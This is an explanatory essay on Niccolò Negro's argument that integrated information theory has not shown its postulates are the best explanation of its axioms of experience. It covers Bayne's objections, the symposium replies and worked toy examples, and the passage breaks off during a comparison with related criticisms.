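# Niccolò Negro on whether integrated information theory can explain consciousness from consciousness itself

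## What integrated information theory claims and how it argues

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004 and has revised several times since. Tononi and his colleagues start from experience itself, listing the properties that they think every experience must have, and then work out what a physical system would have to be like to account for them. Most researchers in the field instead start from brain recordings and behaviour, and look for the neural activity that accompanies conscious experience. In *Can the Integrated Information Theory Explain Consciousness from Consciousness Itself?* (2022), the philosopher Niccolò Negro asked whether IIT's step from the properties of experience to a physical account succeeds. Negro argues that we can't yet tell, because even if the list of properties is right, supporters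 of IIT have not given enough information to judge whether their physical account explains those properties better than a rival account would. Negro calls this the self-evidencing problem.

Negro is a philosopher of consciousness science who wrote a doctoral thesis on IIT at Monash University in Australia, where one supervisor was Tim Bayne, a critic of the theory. According to the Azrieli Foundation's profile page *Niccolo Negro*, Negro then took up a fellowship at Tel Aviv University. Negro's website describes work that defends IIT from some objections and also criticises it, and the 2022 paper does both.

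### Why start from experience

Negro presents IIT's starting point as appealing because its competitors have reached an impasse. One competitor, global neuronal workspace theory, holds that a content becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely enough for memory, speech and planning to use it. Another, recurrent processing theory, holds that feedback among sensory areas can be enough. Researchers build such theories from experiments that pair people's reports with recordings of their brains. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, describe a typical experiment. A volunteer views a red grating with the left eye and a green grating with the right, but experiences only one at a time, switching every few seconds. The images never change, so any brain signal that changes with the reports is a candidate for the neural basis of the experience.

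But the signal might come from the act of reporting rather than from consciousness, since noticing, remembering and pressing a button also involve the brain. Researchers who think consciousness can't exist apart from the ability to report it will count the signal as part of consciousness, while those who think it can, such as the neuroscientist Victor Lamme, have reason to discount it. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the same data fit several incompatible theories equally well. Negro quotes the philosopher Ian Phillips, who wrote of the dispute over whether consciousness requires cognition that "we do not know how to find out".

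Some experimenters have tried to avoid the problem by using eye movements or pupil size, rather than reports, to track experience, though critics doubt that this is enough. Negro allows that better methods and more data may eventually break the deadlock. But some of the best-known evidence for IIT has the same weakness. When researchers send a magnetic pulse into the cortex of a conscious person, the electrical response is varied and widespread; in deep sleep or under anaesthesia it stays local and stereotyped. In *Integrated information theory*, a largely sympathetic review, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) judge that these results fit weaker versions of IIT just as well, and arguably global workspace theory too. Any advantage IIT has over its rivals must therefore come from somewhere other than these experiments.

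Starting from phenomenology, which means experience as it appears to the person having it, may avoid this problem. Theorists examine their own experience directly instead of relying on reports, so the processes that produce reports cannot contaminate the starting data. They still need brain and behavioural data to test the theory once it is built. *Axioms & Postulates* (Hendren, Grasso and colleagues, 2024) also gives a practical reason for starting from experience. The brain has around 80 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, and without some guidance we have little idea what to look for in it. The number of neurons is a poor guide. Tononi and Koch note that the cerebellum holds 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons (their count), yet patients who lose most of it do not complain of diminished consciousness.

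All this assumes that people know their own experience in an unusually direct way. Negro reads IIT as relying on something close to what Bertrand Russell called acquaintance, in which nothing stands between the experience and the person's awareness of it. Russell's test was whether you could doubt that the thing exists. You can doubt that there is a tree outside your window, since you might be dreaming, but you can't doubt that you are having an experience. In other sciences, data are evidence for a separate phenomenon, as thermometer readings are evidence for the melting point of lead. On the acquaintance view, how an experience appears is both the datum and the phenomenon to be explained.

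Negro describes this arrangement as scientifically unorthodox, but it is more modest than it may sound. Someone can hold that we know directly how experience appears without holding that introspection reveals what experience ultimately is.

### The axioms and the postulates

Tononi and his colleagues call the properties on their list axioms. An axiom must be true of every conceivable experience, which they test by trying to imagine an experience without it. Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, apply this test to unity. They argue that anyone who imagines an experience containing both a flash and a bang has imagined a single "flashbang". Colour and pain fail the test because experiences without them are easy to imagine. Space, time and the sense of self also fail, although less obviously, since people report losing them in meditation or under drugs. Bayne and others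 doubt that the test is as reliable as these examples suggest.

Each axiom has a matching postulate, which states what the physical substrate of an experience must be like. In IIT, to exist physically is to have cause–effect power, the ability to be affected and to produce effects. An investigator could in principle measure this power by setting the units of a system to every possible state and recording how probable each following state is. IIT uses only the resulting table of probabilities and makes no further use of mass, charge or the laws of physics.

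The table below follows the current version of the theory, which Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) set out in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*. Negro discusses the version from 2014 and 2015, and the last column shows where that version differs.

| Property | Axiom: every experience... | Postulate: the substrate's cause–effect power... | In the 2014–2015 version |
|---|---|---|---|
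| Existence (the "zeroth" axiom) | exists: there is something | must be real: the units take and make a difference | No separate entry; part of "intrinsic existence" |
| Intrinsicality | is intrinsic: it exists for itself | must be intrinsic: the substrate takes and makes a difference within itself | Joined with existence as "intrinsic existence" |
| Information | is specific: it is this one | must be specific: the present state selects one particular cause state and effect state | The postulate concerned the probabilities of all possible past and future states |
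| Integration | is unitary: a whole, irreducible to separate experiences | must be unitary: the whole set of units specifies the cause–effect state in a way that separate subsets do not | The postulate applied to the entire cause–effect structure |
| Exclusion | is definite: it is this whole | must be definite: exactly this set of units specifies the cause–effect state | The axiom also gave experience a definite speed of flow |
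| Composition | is structured: it has distinctions, and relations that bind them | must be structured: subsets of units have their own causes and effects (distinctions), which can overlap (relations) | Came second in the list, and mentioned distinctions but not relations |

Tononi and Koch illustrate integration with the example of seeing the word HONEYMOON in the middle of a blank page. You have one experience of the whole word, not an experience of HONEY on the left plus a separate experience of MOON on the right. Tononi and Boly illustrate exclusion with the edges of the visual field. You see its left and right sides, no less (the left side only) and no more (the space behind your head).

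The physical side is harder to picture, and a toy system helps. Take two units, A and B, each of which is either on or off, and let each copy the other at every step. If A is on and B is off, then at the next step A will be off and B will be on, with probability 1. To check whether the pair works as a whole, cut the link from A to B and replace it with noise, so that B receives "on" or "off" at random. A still copies B correctly, but B now turns on only half the time. The probability of the correct next state has fallen from 1 to 1/2. Albantakis and colleagues measure this kind of loss with a logarithm, weighted by the original probability:

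loss = p × log₂(p ÷ p after the cut) = 1 × log₂(1 ÷ ½) = log₂(2) = 1 bit

If each unit instead copies only itself, the same cut makes no difference, because A never influenced B. The correct next state has probability 1 with or without the cut, so the loss is log₂(1) = 0. On IIT's account, the two units are separate and do not form a whole. The loss also depends on how reliably the units copy. If each unit in the original pair copied the other correctly nine times out of ten, the probability of the expected next state would be 0.81 before the cut and 0.45 after it, and the loss would drop to about 0.69 bits.

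This simplified calculation covers only effects, so the 1 bit is not the pair's official score. The full measure, written φ (small phi), also covers how well the present state picks out its cause, and takes the lower of the two results. Calculating it requires searching the possible cuts for the one that does the least damage relative to the number of connections it affects. If A influences B but B never influences A, cutting the link from B to A changes nothing, so the system scores zero. IIT therefore implies that purely feed-forward networks, in which signals travel only one way, are not conscious, however complicated they are.

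Many overlapping sets of units can have a φ above zero. Under the exclusion postulate, only the one with the highest φ is a candidate for consciousness, and it is called a complex. In a three-unit example from Albantakis and colleagues, one pair of units has a φ of 0.17, all three units together have 0.13, and one member of the pair on its own has 0.04, so the pair is the complex.

Under the composition postulate, an investigator must then work out the causes and effects that every subset of the complex specifies, and how these overlap. Together these form the complex's cause–effect structure. Adding up the φ values of all its parts gives Φ (capital phi), IIT's proposed measure of the quantity of consciousness. These structures grow extremely fast as units are added. Tononi and Boly report that two on/off units can have at most 3 distinctions and 7 relations, while five can have up to 31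 distinctions and more than two billion relations. As Barrett and colleagues emphasise, nobody has computed Φ for a real physical system.

### The explanatory identity

IIT's central claim, the explanatory identity, is that the cause–effect structure of a complex accounts for every property of an experience, and nothing else is needed. The quantity of consciousness corresponds to Φ, and how the experience feels corresponds to how the structure fits together.

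This is a much stronger claim than that brain states correlate with experience. Tononi and Koch define a neural correlate of consciousness as the minimal neural mechanisms jointly sufficient for a particular conscious percept. If researchers found the correlate of seeing red, they would know which neurons to watch, but not why activity in those neurons goes with red rather than with the sound of a violin or with nothing at all. The explanatory identity is meant to explain this by giving each feature of the experience its own counterpart in the structure.

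The most developed example is the experience of space. Grasso, Hendren and Tononi (2026), in *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure*, argue that space feels extended because it consists of regions that include one another, overlap, and merge into larger regions. They then argue that a grid of units with links between neighbours has a matching cause–effect structure, in which the causes and effects of its subsets include one another, overlap, and merge in the same pattern. If the identity holds, changing the connections in the grid should change how space feels, even if the activity of the neurons stays comparable. This testable prediction distinguishes the identity from a correlation with neural activity. The programme is far from complete. They describe their treatment of objects as still under development and their treatment of colours and pains as a proof of concept. It remains a conjecture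 that the structure accounts for *every* property of experience.

The word "identity" can also mislead. For Tononi and Boly, experience comes first, and the cause–effect structure is an account of it in terms that an outside observer can use. They deny that they are matching up two separate things, an experience and a structure. Nor do they mean that experience is "nothing but" a cause–effect structure, a reading that Grasso, Juel and colleagues (2024) reject in *Glossary of IIT Terms*. Barrett and colleagues distinguish this "strong" IIT from a "weak" form, in which researchers look for brain measures that help to explain features of consciousness in particular experimental settings, without claiming an identity. Negro's question is about the strong form.

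### What Negro grants

In Negro's reading, the explanatory identity depends on how theorists arrived at the postulates. Integrated information counts as a measure of consciousness because they derived it from consciousness. If the derivation is unreliable, Φ may measure consciousness poorly or measure something else. Tononi and Koch acknowledged in 2015 that no one had proved that the axioms lead to only one set of postulates. Negro accepts three contested assumptions for the sake of argument so that he can focus on the step from axioms to postulates.

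Negro grants that experience can guide scientific inquiry. Others, including Michael Cohen and Daniel Dennett, disagree because they think scientific data must come from objective, third-person measurement. Negro defended IIT's starting point against the "unfolding argument" in an earlier paper, *Phenomenology-first versus third-person approaches in the science of consciousness* (2020). That argument holds that any network with feedback has a feed-forward equivalent that behaves identically, so no experiment on behaviour could confirm IIT's claim that only one of them is conscious.

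Negro also grants that the axioms capture all the essential features of experience, although Bayne denies that all the listed properties are essential and other critics think the list is incomplete.

The remaining assumption is that we know these features by acquaintance. Illusionists such as the philosopher Keith Frankish reject this assumption because they think introspection misrepresents what is going on in our minds.

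## Whether the axioms are self-evident

Negro assumes for the sake of argument that IIT's axioms are true of every experience. Bayne (2018), in *On the axiomatic foundations of the integrated information theory of consciousness*, had already argued that they can't support the theory in the way it requires. Bayne thinks an axiom should be self-evident, so that anyone who understands it and thinks about it seriously can see that it is true. It should also constrain a theory of consciousness by ruling out some account that a researcher might otherwise accept. Bayne argues that none of the five axioms in the 2014–2015 version of IIT meets both requirements. An axiom may be obvious when read cautiously, but then it is compatible with every theory, and reasonable people deny the bolder readings that would rule some theories out.

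This standard is demanding, but Tononi and his colleagues invited it. In a 2014 paper that Bayne quotes, they described the axioms as truths that "cannot be doubted and do not need proof". They also want the theory to cover infants, animals, brain-damaged patients and machines, so an axiom has to hold for every possible conscious being.

### Existence, composition, information and exclusion

Perhaps nobody can seriously doubt that consciousness exists, but any theory that sets out to explain consciousness already assumes this. The axiom of intrinsic existence may also include a stronger claim, that whether something is conscious depends only on the thing itself. This would exclude externalist theories, such as Fred Dretske's, on which your conscious state depends partly on your history or surroundings. Bayne considers these theories controversial, but not so clearly wrong that an axiom could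 rule them out.

The axiom of composition has a similar difficulty. No theory denies that ordinary adult experience contains many elements at once, such as a piano, a blue colour and a book. Theories disagree about how the brain produces this variety, and the axiom doesn't help to settle that. It also isn't obvious that the experience of a newborn, a meditator or a very simple organism has several elements. Bayne thinks IIT is badly placed to insist that it does, because Tononi wrote in 2008 that even a photodiode, a sensor that only distinguishes light from dark, "is not completely unconscious". Barrett and colleagues point out that IIT allows an experience with a single component and excludes only an experience with none, which eases the conflict with the photodiode but means that the axiom rules out less.

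Bayne finds the axiom of information the most puzzling. It says that each experience is the particular way it is, but that is true of everything, including toasters. A more interesting claim would be that you can have one kind of experience only if you can have many others. Tononi suggested something like this when he wrote that seeing a light screen involves distinguishing it from a red screen, a blue screen and every frame of every film. Taken literally, this is implausible, because people with achromatopsia have lost the ability to see colours but still see light and dark. Bayne also considers the claim that the content of a conscious state depends entirely on its relations to the system's other states, but this theory of content is disputed and implies that two people can't share any one content unless they share them all.

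Tononi and Koch included in this axiom the claim that each experience differs from other possible experiences. Tononi and Boly now state only that every experience is "this one", and treat its difference from others as a consequence. The newer wording is harder to deny but closer to the remark about toasters.

Exclusion, the claim that experience is definite, might mean only that some things are in your experience and others are not. You see the bed in front of you, but you don't experience your blood pressure. Every theory accepts this. The axiom would be more informative if it ruled out borderline cases, but Bayne thinks that experience may well contain them. When you look at a tiger, you may not experience any exact number of stripes. The older axiom's claim that experience has a definite speed is no more helpful, since Tononi and his colleagues put the length of a conscious moment anywhere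 from a few tens to a few hundred milliseconds. Barrett and colleagues, who don't contest the axioms, describe exclusion as a reasonable assumption that is "not obvious from introspection". If they are right, at least one axiom isn't self-evident in the way that IIT requires.

### Three readings of integration

The axiom of integration matters most for Negro's argument, because he later uses it as his main example. Tononi and his colleagues illustrate it with cases such as a red triangle, which you don't experience as a colourless triangle plus a shapeless redness. Bayne objects that they never define the unity these examples are meant to show, and tries three definitions.

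One is representational unity, which two experiences have when they belong to a larger experience whose content is more than the two contents added together. Seeing HONEYMOON as a single word is an example, since you could see HONEY and MOON without seeing the longer word. The axiom would then be that all of a person's experiences at one time are unified in this way. Bayne thinks this is false even of humans. People with associative agnosia, as he describes it, see the parts and features of an object but can't combine them into a perception of the whole. Hearing birdsong while feeling a dull pain in your calves is an everyday counterexample, since the two don't combine into anything comparable to a word.

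Bayne takes a stronger notion, gestalt unity, from the philosopher Barry Dainton. Two experiences have gestalt unity when neither could exist without the other. If everything in an experience were unified in this way, your pain could not have occurred without that birdsong, and nobody could share the pain without also sharing the rest of your experience. Researchers who study how people see shapes, however, assume that two people in very different moods can have the same experience of a shape.

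The remaining definition of integration concerns how experiences are put together. Atomists think that your overall experience consists of simpler experiences, perhaps a visual one, a bodily one and a mood, joined by some relation. Holists think that the overall experience is the basic unit and that the sights, feelings and moods within it are only differences in its content. Integration might mean that holism is true. Bayne has defended a restricted form of holism, but he doesn't think it could be an axiom. Atomists and holists can agree about how experience appears while disagreeing about what underlies it, which we can't discover through introspection. Even if holism is true of humans, it may not be true of every conscious being.

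### Can introspection show what all experience must be like?

In 2019 the philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch responded to Bayne in The Brains Blog's online *Symposium on Bayne*. She argued that an axiom can be self-evident even if researchers disagree about it. In her view, the axioms need only be self-evident on introspection, and most externalists reject the intrinsic character of consciousness for other reasons, such as wanting consciousness to fit with the rest of science. She added that people can misjudge an experience they are directly aware of. Mørch accepted that IIT then needs some way to tell good judgements from bad ones, and suggested that experiments on the postulates might help.

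This is a fair objection to Bayne's use of disagreement, but his reply raises a harder problem. Bayne trusts introspection about what his experience is like, but doubts that it can reveal what reality must be like for him to have that experience. He would need to know this to judge whether consciousness is intrinsic. He also doubts that people can learn from their own case what every possible experience must be like. Even if human experience is always unified, humans might be unusual, so this gives us little reason to think that an octopus's experience is unified too. Mørch agreed that this is a difficult issue and that the argument from the axioms has to presuppose that introspection gives insight into consciousness as such.

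Mørch defends that presupposition by arguing that we may have no alternative. Reports and familiar behaviour help us recognise consciousness in humans and similar animals, but not in unresponsive patients, machines or very different species. A theory that covers those cases needs a principle that goes beyond observation, and the most plausible source for one is our own experience. This is a reason to hope that introspection can supply such a principle, but it is not evidence that it can, since a general theory of consciousness might be unattainable.

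Bayne proposes treating consciousness as a natural kind, a category like gold or hepatitis that exists in nature and has an underlying basis scientists can discover. Researchers studying hepatitis began with signs and symptoms that tended to occur together. They then found viruses that explained the pattern, and tests for those viruses now show who has the disease. Researchers on consciousness could likewise begin with attention, working memory, deliberate control of behaviour and features of experience, and look for mechanisms that explain why these cluster. None of the signs would have to be essential, and cases where some occur without the others would be useful evidence. IIT could be developed within this approach, and Bayne thinks one point in its favour is that it seems to have a natural explanation of why human experience is typically unified.

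This approach doesn't need self-evident truths, but it is also hard to apply to unfamiliar cases. Mørch pointed out that the mechanism behind human consciousness will belong to many kinds. Some may be broad enough to include machines, while others may cover only brains like ours, and the method doesn't determine which kind matters. Bayne agreed "wholeheartedly" that this is a challenge. Neither approach, then, gives us a secure way to extend conclusions about human consciousness to an octopus or a machine.

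Klein was more sympathetic to Bayne but thought that the axioms might have another use. Euclid's postulates once seemed obvious truths about space. Mathematicians later found consistent geometries that contradict one of them, and physicists found evidence that such a geometry describes space-time better. Geometers can still use Euclid's postulates to define and study a class of structures without assuming that anything real fits. Klein suggested treating IIT's axioms and postulates the same way, as the definition of a model that researchers can then compare with the world. This would preserve the mathematics but give up the claim that Negro later examines, that the axioms' connection with experience gives us a reason to believe the postulates.

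### Negro's comments on the symposium

Negro joined the discussion in the comments and questioned one of Bayne's two requirements. He thinks the axioms are descriptions of experience, so they only need to match what a person finds through introspection. If they also constrain theories, that is a consequence of their accuracy and not a condition for being an axiom. Mørch replied that guiding research is the usefulness Bayne was asking for, and that IIT depends on it. Both points seem right. A description can be true without being informative, but Tononi and his colleagues want to infer the postulates from the axioms, and a description consistent with every theory gives little reason to prefer one set of postulates to another.

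Negro also commented that the list of axioms might be incomplete. The axioms describe experience as a scene that exists, has structure and so on, and he called this picture rather "passive". His own experience also included a feeling of being "a potential modifier of that scene". He asked how the theory would change if this became an axiom.

Mørch doubted that adding a sense of agency to the axioms would change much, since the first postulate already requires a conscious system to have causal power over itself. She also thought that it doesn't qualify as an axiom, because we can conceive of conscious creatures without it. In IIT 4.0, Albantakis and colleagues consider "will", the sense that experience offers an opportunity for action, but leave it out of the axioms for the same reason.

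Albantakis and colleagues argue that the postulates are sufficient for consciousness because the list of essential properties is complete and each property has a postulate. If the sense of agency were also essential, a system could satisfy all the postulates and still lack something that consciousness requires. Their answer to Negro therefore depends on how well we can judge what is conceivable.

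### The conceivability test

Supporters of IIT count a property of experience as essential only if trying to imagine an experience without it leads to a contradiction. *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* (2026) compares this method to proof by negation in mathematics, and to Descartes's argument that you can't doubt your own thinking without thinking. Space fails the test, since you can imagine an experience that consists only of a smell without having to add a sense of space.

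In Tononi and Boly's "flashbang" example, the contradiction is supposed to appear when you try to make the flash and the bang completely independent. If you still imagine them together, you have imagined a single whole. If you imagine them in separate experiences, each of those experiences is unitary, as Albantakis and colleagues point out. Either way, you have failed to imagine an experience that isn't unitary.

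This argument also shows that Tononi and Boly mean something weaker than the kinds of unity Bayne considered. The flash and the bang don't have to be related, any more than the birdsong and the pain do, as long as they occur within one experience. The agnosia case is then not a counterexample, because a patient who can't combine the parts of an object may still experience those parts together.

But the weaker claim looks trivial. The argument works whatever the flash and the bang are like, because anything experienced together counts as one experience and anything experienced apart as two. If an octopus turned out to have several separate experiences at once, each would still be unitary. The axiom would still hold, but we couldn't have used it to predict how many experiences the animal has. On this interpretation, integration is self-evident but uninformative, which is one side of Bayne's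 dilemma.

The test for information has the same weakness. Tononi and Boly argue that if you conceive of a different experience, it will be *that* one. But that is trivially true of anything. Composition is harder to dismiss as trivial, but the test gives it less support. Tononi and Boly argue that any experience you conceive of must be some way, and so must be structured in that way. But something can be a particular way without having parts. *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* concedes that introspection can't break redness down any further, so it is hard to see how introspection could show that an experience of nothing but redness has several parts.

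The test is also less reliable when it rejects a property than when it accepts one. Deriving a contradiction would show that an experience without the property is impossible, but we may fail to notice a contradiction that exists. Reports of losing the sense of agency in meditation may help, but using them means relying on other people's reports, which IIT's starting point was supposed to avoid. Phillips and Tsuchiya (2024), who want to build on the axioms, also have doubts about their status. In *Towards a (meta-)mathematical theory of consciousness*, they find it unclear whether the axioms are necessary, partly because they are presented informally, and try to restate them in category theory, a branch of mathematics about relations between structures.

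Supporters of IIT can reasonably reply to the charge of triviality that an obvious truth can have important consequences when combined with other assumptions, so the axioms needn't rule out any theory by themselves. Tononi and Boly acknowledge that denying a postulate, unlike denying an axiom, leads to no absurdity, since anyone can consider a physical system that isn't integrated. On this view, the claims that set IIT apart from other theories first appear in the postulates. But then the axioms' self-evidence does little to support those claims unless the step from axioms to postulates is sound.

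Negro's 2022 paper is about that step, so he leaves the dispute over the axioms aside. His problem arises even if all the axioms are true. For example, if every experience is a unified whole, as the axiom of integration requires, we still need a reason to think that an irreducible set of causes and effects is the best physical explanation of its unity.

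## Whether the postulates follow from the axioms

Supporters of IIT have described the step from axioms to postulates in different ways. Earlier papers describe "translating" the axioms and "deriving" the postulates, while Albantakis and colleagues write that they infer the necessary and sufficient properties of the substrate. How far the axioms support the postulates depends on the kind of inference used.

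### Four readings of the step

Bayne thought deduction was the most natural reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that in a deduction, the conclusion has to be true if the premises are. If the postulates followed from the axioms in this way, anyone who accepted the axioms would have to accept the postulates.

The philosopher Kelvin McQueen (2018), in *Interpretation-Neutral Integrated Information Theory*, argued that the postulates don't follow from the axioms. He objected to the older information postulate, which required a system's present state to constrain its possible past and future states, because "the axiom says nothing about past or future, cause or effect". He said these notions had been "smuggled" into the postulate. He still thinks IIT is worth keeping, but he would drop the axiomatic method, defend the theory on other grounds, and leave it open whether consciousness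 is fundamental or physical.

Negro agrees that McQueen's objection would be correct if the inference were a deduction, because the conclusion of a deduction can't contain more information than its premises. Supporters of IIT now explicitly list the missing notion, cause–effect power, among their starting assumptions on their wiki page *Axioms & Postulates*. But adding it doesn't produce a valid deduction. If every experience is unitary and everything physical consists of cause–effect power, it follows that the substrate of an experience has cause–effect power, but not that this power is unitary. For that, we would also have to assume that a substrate shares the properties of the experience it accounts for, and explanations often don't need such an assumption. For example, chemists explain why water is liquid without supposing that a single water molecule is liquid.

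Negro interprets the step from axioms to postulates as abduction, or inference to the best explanation. Bayne's example is inferring from wet streets that it rained last night. The conclusion goes beyond the evidence and might be false, since a street-cleaning truck could have passed. Bayne pointed out in 2018 that, on this reading, supporters of IIT would need to appeal to considerations outside the axioms and show that their postulates explain the axioms better than competing accounts. He added that they hadn't considered any competitors. He found abduction much more plausible than deduction, but doubted that they had it in mind, since nobody would say that they had "translated" wet streets into rain.

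Negro cites passages by Tononi, Matteo Grasso and Christof Koch that do describe the step as an inference to the best explanation. Bayne had already seen the basic difficulty, but Negro adds an account of how such an inference could work when almost the only evidence for a hypothesis is the thing it explains. He also works through a rival postulate and specifies what supporters of IIT would have to provide.

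Bayne mentions a weaker possibility, that the axioms are only a heuristic which suggests postulates to investigate but gives no reason to believe them. Supporters would then not need to justify the inference from axioms to postulates, but they could no longer cite Φ's origin in the axioms as a reason to count it as a measure of consciousness. They would have to justify it with data from brains and behaviour, as other theorists do. Bayne considers this the least plausible reading of what they have written.

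Chis-Ciure (2022), in *The Transcendental Deduction of Integrated Information Theory*, proposes a further reading based on Kant. A transcendental deduction, which isn't a deduction in the logician's sense, tries to justify our use of certain basic concepts by showing that we couldn't have experience or knowledge without them. Chis-Ciure argues that IIT rests on nine such concepts, which he calls categories, and that the axioms and postulates both come from them. The postulates would then match the axioms because the axioms apply these concepts to experience and the postulates apply them to cause–effect power.

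This would explain why IIT pairs unitary experience with unitary cause–effect power, but we would still have to choose between explanations. We would need a reason to think that the concept of unity applies to the substrate in the same way as to the experience, an assumption that the example of water calls into question. Chis-Ciure also distinguishes the conceptual postulates from their formalized versions, and a shared concept of unity doesn't by itself determine which mathematical test of unity to use.

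### The burglar and the repairperson

Negro explains how the inference might work using what the philosopher of science Carl Hempel called a self-evidencing explanation. In Peter Lipton's example, you find a footprint outside your window and infer that a burglar has been there. The burglar explains the footprint, and the footprint is an essential part of your only evidence for the burglar. This is circular in a sense, but Hempel and Lipton both regard it as harmless. Explaining why the footprint is there is different from giving a reason to believe that a burglar left it.

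On Negro's account, each postulate explains why experience has the property stated in the corresponding axiom, and the fact that experience has that property is the main reason to believe the postulate. Supporters of IIT could therefore explain consciousness from consciousness itself without arguing in a vicious circle, but only if the explanation is both acceptable and successful.

An explanation is acceptable if its supporters don't use the hypothesis to answer doubts about the evidence. If a neighbour says the mark outside your window isn't a footprint, you can't reply that it must be one because a burglar was there. The mark is your only reason to think there was a burglar.

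Negro thinks IIT meets this condition. Bayne used associative agnosia to question whether all experience is unified. It would be viciously circular for IIT's supporters to reply that the patients' experience must be unified because their brains have an irreducible cause–effect structure. But they can reply instead that Bayne has misunderstood the axiom, whose truth is evident in experience. Negro doesn't judge whether this reply is convincing. He claims only that it doesn't depend on the postulate. The reply is harder to apply to agnosia than he suggests, because neither Bayne nor the supporters can inspect a patient's experience. The supporters would have to argue that experience without unity is inconceivable, but that argument doesn't depend on the postulate either.

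An explanation succeeds if it is the best one available. A repairperson on the way to the roof could have left the same footprint, so the footprint supports that hypothesis in the same way as it supports the burglar hypothesis. You can choose between them only by using what Negro calls background knowledge, such as the local crime rate and the fact that nobody has scheduled repairs.

Negro doesn't express the point in probabilities, but Bayes's theorem makes it easy to see:

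odds of burglar to repairperson after seeing the footprint = (probability of the footprint if a burglar came ÷ probability of the footprint if a repairperson came) × odds before seeing it

If a burglar and a repairperson would each leave such a footprint with probability 0.8, the fraction in brackets is 1 and the footprint doesn't change the odds. If burglars are ten times as common as repairpeople in your street, the odds are 10 to 1 before and after you look outside. The footprint shows that somebody was there, but you favour the burglar only because of what you already knew.

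### The argument and its main example

Negro's argument can be laid out as follows.

1. IIT's claim that Φ measures consciousness depends on having derived the postulates from the axioms.
2. Supporters of IIT infer each postulate as the best explanation of the matching axiom.
3. This inference succeeds only if the postulate explains its axiom better than any rival does.
4. For each axiom, it is possible to formulate a rival postulate that also seems to explain it.
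5. The axiom doesn't determine which of these postulates is better, so we need background knowledge to rank them.
6. Supporters of IIT haven't stated the background knowledge that would favour their postulates.
7. We therefore can't tell whether the inference succeeds, or whether Φ measures consciousness for the reason they give.

The conclusion is the self-evidencing problem. Negro's main example is the axiom of integration, which IIT pairs with the postulate of an irreducible cause–effect structure. Negro's rival postulate resembles global workspace theory. Under it, a mechanism can contribute to consciousness only if it broadcasts its information into a global module, which combines information from different sub-modules. On this account, your experience is unified because everything in it has been combined in the same module.

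The two postulates can disagree about the same system, as an example Negro doesn't discuss shows. The two units described earlier, A and B, each copy the other. Cutting a link between them causes a loss, so the pair passes IIT's test of integration. It fails under the broadcast postulate because it has no global module and no set of sub-modules for one to collect information from.

Now suppose that A and B both send signals to a unit C, which combines them and sends nothing back. Under IIT, the three units together score zero because C has no effect on A or B. But C is a common module that combines information from A and B, so they meet the condition in Negro's postulate, and the verdicts are the reverse of those in the previous example. Under the axiom, any experience is unified, but that doesn't settle which systems have experiences, so we can't use it to decide which postulate is right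 about either system.

Supporters of IIT might reply that their postulate explains unity better. It closely resembles the axiom, since both are about irreducibility. The global module resembles it less closely, and someone might ask why contents that reach one module should form one experience instead of several. This is a reasonable challenge to premise 5, because it compares how well the two postulates explain the axiom without using outside knowledge. But it treats resemblance as a sign of a good explanation, which supporters would have to defend. We can also ask why an irreducible set of causes and effects should form one experience instead of none.

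Premise 4 is less secure than the example may suggest. Besides his own rival postulate for integration, Negro cites McQueen's alternative postulate for information. He also cites Bjorn Merker, Kenneth Williford and David Rudrauf, who think another theory, the projective consciousness model, has a notion of a point of view that may best explain why experience is intrinsic. He gives no rivals for composition or exclusion, and says only that the same reasoning could in principle apply to every axiom.

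### Does each axiom need its own best postulate?

Negro requires each axiom to support "one, and only one, postulate". Ellia and colleagues, who support IIT, asked for less in 2021 when they described their method as inference to a "good enough" explanation. Negro replies in a footnote that this may relax the demand that the postulates be true, but that even a good enough explanation is supposed to be unique.

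Philosophers disagree about whether inference to the best explanation has to select a single hypothesis. In *On the Logical Structure of Best Explanations*, Schupbach describes the objections that it is sometimes more rational to remain undecided between the candidates, and that it sometimes makes sense to accept several of them together. Schupbach thinks a suitable version of the requirement can allow for both. Remaining undecided is close to what Negro recommends for IIT. Accepting both postulates would conflict with the view of Albantakis and colleagues that IIT's postulates are sufficient for consciousness. A system could have both an irreducible cause–effect structure and a global module, but if the global module were also necessary for consciousness, IIT's postulates would not be sufficient.

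A hypothesis can also gain some support from explaining the evidence without being the best explanation. Aizawa (2026) argues in *A Material Theory of Abduction* that scientists sometimes treat a hypothesis's ability to explain some evidence as a reason to believe it. His example is Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who reasoned this way to support their hypothesis that sodium ions flowing into a nerve fibre cause the initial rise of its electrical signal. Similarly, the unity of experience may give us some reason to believe IIT's integration postulate, and Premise 3 is too strong if it denies this. But unity would also give us some reason to believe the broadcast postulate, and supporters of IIT need more than that to establish that consciousness is identical to one particular kind of structure.

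A more serious objection is that Negro compares postulates one at a time, while according to *Axioms & Postulates* we can identify the substrate of consciousness only by applying all of them together. Ambiguous pieces of evidence can be much clearer in combination. A footprint might have come from a repairperson, but a footprint, a forced window and missing jewellery together point to a burglar. Similarly, a postulate that explains one axiom well may fit badly with explanations of the others.

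IIT's postulates do depend on each other in this way. The exclusion postulate selects the set of units with the highest φ, the measure of integration. If we replaced the integration postulate with Negro's rival, global broadcast, exclusion would have nothing to maximise, and we would have to rewrite it too.

If we judge the postulates as a set, a critic has to offer a complete alternative set that explains all the axioms about as well, which Negro doesn't do. The projective consciousness model may be the most promising source of one, because it also starts from first-person experience. But the lack of an alternative so far wouldn't show that IIT's set is the best. Supporters of IIT would still need to say how they compare sets of postulates and what they would count in favour of a rival. The objection makes premise 4 harder to establish, but it doesn't supply the information that Negro says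 is missing.

### How Negro's claim differs from similar criticisms

Negro's argument is easy to confuse with the stronger criticism that Merker, Williford and Rudrauf made in 2021. They argued that IIT's axioms and postulates don't match, so calling it a theory of consciousness is unjustified. In their view, integrated information measures a network's efficiency. Tononi and colleagues (2022), in *IIT, half masked and half disfigured*, replied that this misrepresents the theory, and that a cause–effect structure has nothing to do with how information moves through a network. Albantakis (2022) added that critics shouldn't read too much psychology into the axioms. The axiom of information, for example, means only that an experience is specific, not that anyone has access to information.

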